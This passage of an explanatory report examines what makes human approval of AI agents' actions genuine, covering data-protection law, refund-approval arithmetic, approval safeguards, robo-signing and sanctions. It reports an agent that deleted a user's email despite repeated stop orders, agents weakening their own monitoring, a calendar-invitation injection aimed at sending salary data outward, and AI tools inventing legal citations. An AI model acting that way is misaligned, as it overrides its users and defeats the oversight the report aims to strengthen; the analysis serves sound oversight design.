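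Later that month the two sides were still taking evidence, and the judge had not decided whether the patients could sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue that question until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Legal tests of human involvement

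The same question arises in data protection law, which restricts automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to "solely" automated decisions but doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. In guidance revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

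In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, a company could have escaped the law by splitting the work between software that effectively decides and a person who passes on the result.

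Uber closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The same day, the court required Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions that used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. After these rulings, a company that relies on human review needs to be able to show what the reviewer did.

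In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify when a company needs them for a contract. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change. The new wording would keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so companies would still need to know how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as solely automated.

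The UK has already replaced its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" but lets a minister specify kinds of involvement that do or don't count.

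California's privacy regulations are more precise. They treat technology as replacing a human decision unless someone knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Companies that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply by 1 January 2027.

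| Law | When a person's involvement counts | What follows if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the authorities' guidance | The person can change the decision and considers all relevant data | The organisation needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | It is "meaningful", taking account of profiling | Usually allowed, if people can object and get a human to intervene; stricter for sensitive data |
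| California privacy regulations | The person understands the output, weighs it with other information and can change the result | The company must give notice, explain decisions on request and usually offer an opt-out |

None of these laws determines whether the refund company's manager has complied with company policy. They protect individuals, so they may not cover a business customer, and losing a refund dispute may not affect someone seriously enough for them to apply. But they are the most detailed official attempts to describe a real human decision, and they require much the same things as McNulty did.

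### What the approver needs

Taken together, the cases and laws suggest five conditions for an approval to be the approver's own decision:

1. **Knowledge of the specific action.** The manager has to know which refund she is approving, for whom and why. Knowing how the system usually works was not enough in *Clomon*.
2. **Competence.** She has to understand refunds well enough to recognise a bad one. The EU guidance and the California regulations both ask for some form of competence, as do the oversight duties in the AI Act.
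3. **Power to refuse.** She has to be able to stop the payment without needing permission from someone who only wants the queue cleared.
4. **Time.** None of these laws sets a minimum, but an approver who has four seconds can't meet the other conditions.
5. **Information that doesn't come only from the agent.** She needs to see the order and the warehouse record as well as the agent's account of them.

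Companies probably neglect the last condition most often. Suppose a customer returns three of four machines, but the agent reports in its summary that the warehouse received all four. A manager who studies that summary for ten minutes will still approve the full $7,200, though 30 seconds with the warehouse record would have revealed the error. Gulko had the same problem. His second screen displayed the client's own data, so he could check that the complaint matched the data but not that the data were right.

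The manager can still get the information through software. Making her walk to the warehouse would be pointless when a separate system could put the scan next to the request. But she needs at least one source to check the agent against that doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes.

A company can meet all five conditions on paper and still get poor decisions. The EDPS warned in a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions that common assumptions about how people monitor such systems are often too optimistic. Even trained people can miss serious errors, as the professional testers in Anthropic's trial did when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People may also fail to use the powers they have. A manager may approve a refund because holding it up could mean explaining the delay to an angry customer and an impatient colleague, whereas an approval usually needs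 no explanation.

The company therefore can't reasonably claim that the manager decided if any of these conditions is missing. Meeting them all shows only that she was able to decide, and whether she actually decided depends on what she did with the file.

### What 200 refunds would take

The time condition is the easiest to test with arithmetic. These are the daily totals for the refund company's 200 requests:

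| Time for each request | Total for 200 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, the reported average at Cigna | 4 minutes |
| 4 seconds, as in *Bock* | about 13 minutes |
| 2.4 minutes | 8 hours |
| 5 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The assumed five minutes might be enough to read the complaint, compare the order with the warehouse record, and consider whether anything looks odd. Calling the customer would take longer. But even at five minutes each, the approvals would take one person nearly 17 hours a day, so one manager can't give them all that much attention.

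The company can assign more managers or send them fewer requests. If a manager can realistically review files for six hours a day, 200 requests at five minutes each require three managers. If the present manager can spare only two hours, she can review 24 requests a day, and the company has to decide openly what happens to the other 176. It might raise the threshold for review, adopt a standing rule as company policy, or let an AI reviewer decide them in its own name. If all 200 stay in her queue, she will approve most of them without reading them.

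Some refund requests need more time than others. Suppose 170 of the requests need one minute each and the other 30 need eight. The total is six hours and 50 minutes, which one person could just about manage on a day with no other work. Her average would be about two minutes per request, whether she gave each one the time it needed or hurried through them all at the same pace.

This only helps if somebody can reliably tell the simple requests from the hard ones. If the agent sorts them, it determines how closely the manager checks its work, and a mistaken or dishonest agent could put the worst requests in the one-minute pile. The sorting should rely on facts the agent doesn't control, such as the amount, the warehouse scan and the customer's history.

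### What time can and cannot show

A very short review can show that someone didn't read the file. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person covers 16 words in four seconds. The three sentences that set out Midland's claim against Bock contain nearly 70 words, so just reading them would have taken about 17 seconds. Gulko would have needed more time to consider whether they were true.

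But an approver who spends little time on the approval screen may still know the case well. If the manager spent 20 minutes on the phone with a customer in the morning, she may need only two seconds to approve the refund in the afternoon. McNulty said he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned the relevant facts in some other way, but there was no evidence that he had. A single quick approval is therefore a reason to ask the approver what she knew, but six hundred in one day, with no sign of earlier work on any of them, are much harder to explain.

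The time a reviewer needs also depends on her experience. Someone who has handled refunds for 20 years may see at once that a claim is ordinary, while a new colleague would need several minutes. The law has no reason to penalise her for being faster because she is skilled. But even an expert needs some time, because she can't recognise a problem in a document she hasn't opened.

A short review can show that a manager didn't properly consider a file, but a long one is much weaker evidence that she did. The computer measures only how long the file is open, and she may have been away from her desk. She may also have read every word of an inaccurate summary, or read the right documents while thinking about something else. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of nearly six minutes on the tasks they failed, though they were presumably trying to succeed.

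The length of a review also doesn't show whether the reviewer judged the request or only checked its details. The manager could spend five minutes confirming that the name, the amount and the account number match, and never ask whether the customer's story makes sense. The court in *Nielsen* criticized the lawyer for this kind of review, because he looked only for errors in the data. He spent a few seconds on it, but spending longer on the same checks would not have given him an opinion on whether anyone owed the money.

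## How organisations keep approvals human and how breaches are proved and punished

A manager with plenty of time to review each refund may still let a script answer for her, and the log would look much the same as if she had decided herself. A company that wants her own judgment therefore has to make such substitutes hard to use, and it needs a way to detect their use.

### Six safeguards and their costs

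| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | The agent, or whoever gave it the task, approves its own request | A second qualified person, whom a small team may not have |
| Credentials that only the approver can use | A colleague, script or agent approves in her name | Work stops when she is ill, unless a deputy has separate credentials |
| Approval tied to the exact action | The agent changes a refund after she approves it | She has to approve again after trivial corrections |
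| Expiry | Someone uses an old approval after the facts have changed | Delayed requests come back to her |
| A short list of actions that always need a person | Standing rules and AI reviewers gradually take over the gravest decisions | Urgent actions wait for someone to wake up |
| No agent may alter the approval requirement | The agent raises its own limit or switches off the check | A person has to make even harmless changes to the settings |

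A password stops a colleague from approving in the manager's name, but it doesn't stop her from automating her own approvals, because she can give her script the password. A physical security key that she has to touch for every approval is harder to automate, though she can still touch it 200 times without reading anything. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that more cryptography can't solve this, because a signature never proves that the key's owner intended what followed.

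The payment system can tie an approval to an exact action by computing a short code from the amount, the customer and the destination account when the manager approves. It computes the code again just before paying and stops the payment if the two codes differ. Without this check, an agent could get approval for a $5,200 refund and then change the amount to $7,200, and the log would show the manager's genuine approval for a refund she never saw.

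Expiry dates are easy to set, but the reason for an approval can disappear before the approval expires. Suppose the manager approves a refund at ten in the morning and her approval lasts 24 hours. If the warehouse discovers at noon that a machine is missing, the approval is still valid even though the reason for it has gone. Surapani and colleagues want permissions to lapse when the task changes as well as after a set time, but they found no standard way of doing this in the 89 sources they reviewed.

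They would have a person reapprove payments, deletions, permission changes, software releases and messages to outsiders. At the refund company, "payments" would include every $40 refund, so its list has to be narrower. It might cover refunds above $20,000, changes to a customer's bank details, permanent deletion of records, and any change to the list itself.

The last safeguard protects the others from tampering. An agent that can edit the company's settings could add itself to the list of approvers or extend an expiry date. It could do so without malicious intent, since OpenAI's two agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding work.

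### An agent that forgot to wait

The simplest way to require approval is to tell the agent to wait for it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a small computer in her home. According to her post, quoted by Willison, she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

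The agent started deleting her email anyway. A screenshot of the conversation shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, at 6:02 and, in capital letters, at 6:03. The agent carried on with a command to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" and that she lost her entire inbox, whereas Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* described the loss as a huge chunk of it.

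Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one. The explanation rests on her own diagnosis, but the agent plainly could delete email without her approval.

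She had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked. The test showed that the agent would follow the instruction while it still had it. She would have needed a test inbox as large as the real one to learn whether the agent would keep the instruction.

An agent can therefore lose an instruction as well as misread it, and a safeguard has to work in both cases. If Yue's agent had held a credential that only let it read and label email, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the instruction. The refund company can enforce its approval requirement through the payment system, as it would a spending limit.

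Surapani and colleagues recommend putting such a check both in software close to the agent and in the payment system, because each has a weakness. The software close to the agent has access to the user's original instructions, but an agent may find a way around it. The payment system is much harder to get around, but it receives only a valid request to pay $7,200.

### What the approver should see

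A prompt that says only "Allow this action?" gives the approver little information on which to base a decision. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the approver the operation and its exact details, the system it affects, the kinds of data involved, what the agent is authorised to do, and which sources influenced the request. The approver should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse.

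They illustrate this with an agent asked to summarise a user's meetings for the week. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and email it. Separate software blocks both steps, because the user delegated only calendar reading and because the request came from an untrusted document. The user then sees what the software blocked and why, and can confirm the refusal or make an exception.

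The source of a request is probably the most useful item on their list for the finance manager, because it shows whether the agent's figures come from the warehouse or only from the customer. But Surapani and colleagues reviewed designs and didn't test whether people catch more errors with a fuller screen. They treat the right number of prompts as an open question. A fuller screen also takes longer to read, so it won't help someone who still has 200 to get through.

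### Who may approve an agent's code

Software companies have had to turn these principles into settings because agents now write much of their code. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, developers propose changes by opening pull requests, and a project can require approvals before anyone merges them. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors can't approve their own pull requests. The same rule applies to someone who assigned the task to Copilot, GitHub's AI agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer has to approve the agent's work.

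Since September 2026, an AI has been able to supply a required approval on GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a pull request requires. The setting is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or a single project, and can limit it to certain files. If a developer adds new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

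A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A company that turns on both features should test whether Copilot can give the approval for code that Copilot wrote. If it can, the record would show two different accounts, which formally satisfies separation of duties, but the reviewer might make the same mistakes as the author.

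Copilot's review instructions also bear on the rule that no agent may alter the approval requirement. A project can give Copilot written instructions on how to review, and GitHub notes that Copilot reads them from the version of the project that contains the proposed changes. This lets developers try out new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets whoever proposes a change rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. An administrator can at least keep the instruction files off the list of files that Copilot may approve.

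In 2022, GitHub introduced a setting that stops automated workflows from approving pull requests, because a developer could use one to merge code that nobody else had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). It still counted such approvals by default to avoid disrupting existing projects. GitHub also requires a person to click before automated workflows run on Copilot's changes, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can turn off this requirement to save time (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

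GitLab lets a company set each of an agent's tools to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a project can make the company's setting stricter but not looser, and an agent gets no tools if the system can't determine the rules. But a tool defaults to "always allow" if nobody has set a rule for it. A company can also let named automated accounts bypass approval under GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes letting GitLab's own AI reviewer count as an approver, but would keep human reviews for customers in regulated industries.

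An "approved" status on these platforms therefore no longer implies that a person approved the change. A company that has promised its customers human review has to check its settings and who can override them, since administrators on GitHub can merge a change that has no approvals.

### Detecting an approval that nobody made

A company can look for sham approvals in several ways, and each can accuse a careful manager or clear a careless one.

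Planted requests are the most direct test. If someone slips five false claims into a month's requests and the manager approves all five, she probably isn't reading them. A single miss proves little, because a manager who catches 80 percent of false claims will still miss at least one of five about two times in three. Planted claims may also be easier to spot than real ones, and staff learn to recognise them. A manager who has secretly handed the work to a good AI reviewer will pass too. The test only shows whether something checked the requests, so it is more useful to a company that wants to catch errors than to one that needs the manager's own judgment.

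Refusal rates are simpler to collect. If a manager receives 200 requests a day and four are bad, about 80 bad ones arrive in a month of 20 working days, and the manager should have to explain a month without a single refusal. But if a filter has already removed most of the bad requests, leaving one in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer would refuse only four that month. A plausible refusal rate is also weak evidence of careful review. The lawyer in *Bock* rejected ten of 673 complaints on the day he spent four seconds on Daniel Bock's. Managers who know that someone is counting refusals can also refuse a few honest customers to improve the figure.

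The time spent on each approval can expose a person who clicks quickly, but it's a poor way to catch a script, because whoever writes the script can make it wait three minutes before each approval. Adding up the times works better. Two hundred approvals at three minutes each come to ten hours, which is suspicious if the manager was logged in for only six.

Approvals that arrive in bulk or at odd hours are also worth checking. Forty approvals within one minute suggest a script, as do approvals made while the manager was on a flight. But she may have reviewed 40 related claims together and then released them all, which is one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest for tired reviewers. A manager with children may work at eleven at night. Checking the hour will also miss a competent cheat, who will run the script during office hours.

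Once a week, an auditor could also pick three of the previous day's large refunds and ask the approver, with each file open, why she approved them. She won't remember every detail of 200 requests, but she should be able to point to what persuaded her. Expecting these questions gives her a reason to read the files, and an explanation is harder to fake than a statistic. But the reviews take up her time and the auditor's, and people who have to justify themselves every week may feel distrusted.

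### Why courts rely on records

Courts have mostly stopped making senior officials testify about how they reached their decisions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over the Kansas City stockyards, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been questioned this way. It reasoned that courts and agencies work together to do justice and that each is entitled to its independence. The Court also held that the Secretary could decide the case even though he had already expressed strong views on it.

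Anyone who suspects that an official merely signed what a program produced will therefore depend mostly on documents. A useful log records what the approver saw, which version of the request she opened and when, and whether a person, a rule or an AI made the decision. Surapani and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to alter the log, because an attacker who took control of the agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

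Private companies don't have the Secretary's protection, but questioning their staff can still be slow. In 2010, the inspector general of the US housing department investigated foreclosures at Wells Fargo. The bank at first named 14 people who signed or notarised documents and restricted access to them. Its lawyers interviewed the staff first and later sat in on the investigators' interviews. The bank eventually disclosed 35 people, and investigators spoke to 33.

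### Six hundred documents a day

Those interviews exposed what Americans call robo-signing. In about half of US states, a bank has to go to court to foreclose on a home, and an employee often swears in an affidavit that the bank holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind on payments. Judges usually decide these cases on the documents, without a trial, so the affidavit matters a great deal.

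HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found that employees signed affidavits without checking the facts they swore to. Several admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, which allows 48 seconds each in an eight-hour day. Most checked only that their own name was spelled correctly. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" purely so that they could sign, and one had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Notaries, who are supposed to watch people sign, handled up to 1,000 documents a day. Some lent out their stamps, and some notarised unsigned documents.

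This breached several of the safeguards without a computer doing any of the signing. For each document, the bank had a named approver with a senior title, a sworn statement and an independent witness, but none of these measures ensured that anyone read it.

Employees told managers that the workload was impossible and that they were uneasy about swearing to things they hadn't checked. In March 2008 the bank responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from five to seven days to one or two. An email told signers to expect the documents by nine in the morning, return them by noon, and set aside 30 minutes for the job. They often had more than 100 to sign, which left less than 18 seconds for each.

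One middle manager planned a two-week study to prove that her department was understaffed. She and her team began reading and verifying every affidavit before signing it. Within a few days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed, called the study unauthorised, and told her to go back to signing without reading.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a settlement with Wells Fargo and four other mortgage companies. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) lists robo-signing and other abuses, such as deceptive offers to modify loans, so the $25 billion covered more than false signatures. About $20 billion of it went to relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The companies also had to adopt new standards under an independent monitor, who could impose penalties of up to $1 million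 per violation and up to $5 million for some repeat violations.

The settlement still allowed criminal prosecution. In a separate case, according to the Justice Department, Lorraine Brown, a former executive of a mortgage document processing company, received five years in prison for her part in a scheme to file more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents.

### Unchecked work from an AI

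Courts and regulators have applied these old duties to AI without waiting for new laws. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming, lawyers for an injured family filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which an AI tool had invented. In February 2025 the judge fined the lawyer who had used the tool $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were also on the motion had not read it, and the judge fined each of them $1,000. Like the signer in *Pavelic*, they could not rely on a colleague to have checked the motion.

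A judge in Alabama went further that July in *Johnson v. Dunn*, disqualifying three lawyers from the case over invented citations and publicly reprimanding them. She thought fines and embarrassment had failed to deter others. She did not sanction their firm, which she found had acted reasonably to prevent such errors.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar position in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter sent on 2 April to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The agency criticised the company for using AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequately reviewing them. When inspectors pointed out that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires, the company replied that the AI agent had not mentioned the requirement. The FDA told the company that if it resumed production,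 anything an AI agent produced for this purpose must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving procedures and checking products.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described this as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing duties, but NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counted three earlier warning letters that mentioned AI. The main regulation the FDA relied on is decades older than AI agents and makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

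Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had sold products without testing them for microbes, so the letter shouldn't be read as a finding that AI agents make drugs unsafe. A human signature might not have helped much, because someone who had never heard of process validation would probably have approved the AI's documents without noticing that it was missing. The review the FDA demands is therefore useful only if the reviewer knows the subject.

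### Undoing the act or punishing someone

When an approval turns out to be a sham, the law can cancel what was approved, punish whoever signed, or punish the organisation.

Cancelling suits cases in which the approval was used against someone. The court in *Adams* quashed two convictions because the wrong minister had made the decision, and a judge can disregard a motion that cites invented cases. Cancelling needs no proof of motive, and it removes the benefit of cheating. But if the refund company could cancel every refund that its manager had approved without reading, honest customers would have to return money they were owed. Cancelling also comes too late for many actions. The mortgage settlement set aside $1.5 billion for cash payments to borrowers who had lost their homes, because by then many of the houses belonged to someone else. Similarly, a ruling that Yue had never approved the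 deletion of her emails would not restore them.

Punishing the signer makes the most sense when the signer controlled the work. A lawyer can look up nine citations in an hour and refuse to file until that is done. The affidavit signers at Wells Fargo had far less choice. Fining a former bank teller for obeying the noon deadline would not have removed the deadline.

An organisation can change deadlines, hire staff and buy better systems, so penalising it can address causes of a breach that an employee can't fix. But it can also treat the penalty as a business expense. The five mortgage companies had to accept a monitor as well as pay. Monitoring is more intrusive than a payment and probably more useful, because someone checks whether staff follow the new procedures. The FDA's letter imposed no fine, but it warned of seizures and court orders, and the company had already stopped making drugs.

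### How large a penalty can be

Companies can also agree on penalties by contract. The refund company might hire a supplier that uses AI to review claims and promises that trained people will step in when the AI fails. The company can't easily tell whether those people could do so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a supplier that backs its promise by agreeing to pay a large sum if the work fails. A supplier with no real human backup would expect to pay often, so it could not afford to make the same offer.

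The sum has to be larger than the value of the work, because the customer won't always be able to prove the failure. In Bauer's model, it has to be at least

v / (θ × (1 − s))

Here v is the value of the work, θ is the chance of proving a failure, and s is the share of that chance lost when the AI doing the work and the AI checking it run on the same underlying model and so make the same mistakes. If the work is worth $60,000 and customers can prove 80 percent of failures, the supplier must promise at least $75,000. If shared mistakes remove a quarter of the chance of proof, the figure rises to $100,000, or 1.67 times the value of the work.

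The supplier can't credibly promise a penalty larger than it could pay, and it gains nothing by promising one larger than a court would enforce. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts enforce a contractual penalty unless it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping capable people in reserve could count as such an interest. But courts would recognise that interest only if suppliers were really selling human backup that customers could trust, and suppliers can do that only if courts enforce large enough penalties.

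The model therefore has more than one stable outcome. If everyone expects courts to enforce only the actual loss, no supplier can prove its worth, courts see nothing to protect, and the expectation comes true. Expectations also sustain themselves if they start above a tipping point, which Bauer puts at 1.77 times the actual loss for England. If insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, suppliers can no longer afford the larger promises, and expectations may fall below the tipping point. They would then stay low even after the insurance returned. In the United States, where courts don't consider this wider interest, only the low outcome is possible.

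Bauer's results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human backup as a legitimate interest, and took the model's numbers from legal sources and earlier calculations rather than estimating them from data. Software has checked part of the mathematics, but that can't show that judges behave as the model assumes. The model also assumes that suppliers write the largest penalty a court might accept, and that a court which doesn't recognise the interest enforces only compensation. Bauer concedes that the parties could avoid the problem by redrafting the penalty as an ordinary term of the contract, so the harm is at most the legal fees. Bauer discloses running a compliance consultancy.

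The model covers contracts between companies, so it can't be used to set the size of a regulator's fine or predict whether the threat of a penalty makes employees read more carefully. But its basic arithmetic applies more widely. If only one sham approval in 20 is detected, the penalty has to be 20 times the gain from cheating to remove the incentive. Few employees could pay that and few courts would order it, so a company usually gets more from improving detection than from raising the penalty.

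### Better review or better paperwork

People who fear a penalty will do whatever the penalty depends on, so they will tick a box if that is what auditors check. Wells Fargo began training its signers to verify the figures in October 2010, after investigators had arrived. HUD OIG still wasn't satisfied, because the signers compared the affidavits with a screen of compiled figures instead of the bank's underlying records, and could miss any error that also appeared on the screen.

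The middle manager's interrupted study is better evidence about what was wrong. Her team read the affidavits as soon as someone allowed them to, and the work backed up within days. They had lacked time, which threatening whoever set the noon deadline might have given them, but threatening the team would not.

The case for punishing individuals is strongest for lawyers, who control their own filings and can check a citation in minutes. But invented citations kept appearing after the first widely reported fines in 2023. Nobody counts the lawyers who now check every case for fear of a fine, so the fines may have prevented other errors. Still, the continued errors suggest that punishment works slowly on people who don't think they are doing anything risky.

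Some failures of review are unintentional. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans with an AI's help. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made while using the AI. A doctor who sincerely agrees with a wrong answer hasn't knowingly done anything wrong, and a harsher penalty might just make her write longer notes without helping her catch more errors.

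Fear of punishment can also distort decisions. If the manager risks a fine for approving a bad refund but not for refusing a good one, she will refuse more honest customers. If she risks a fine whenever her review times look short, she will leave files open without reading them.

The refund company would do better to punish the approver for things she controls and can't do by accident, such as giving her credentials to a script or signing that she read a file she never opened. It should discipline the finance director for sending her more requests than anyone could read, and protect her when she reports that she can't keep up. If she then runs out of time and leaves requests unapproved, the queue will grow, and the company will learn how many she can review in a day.
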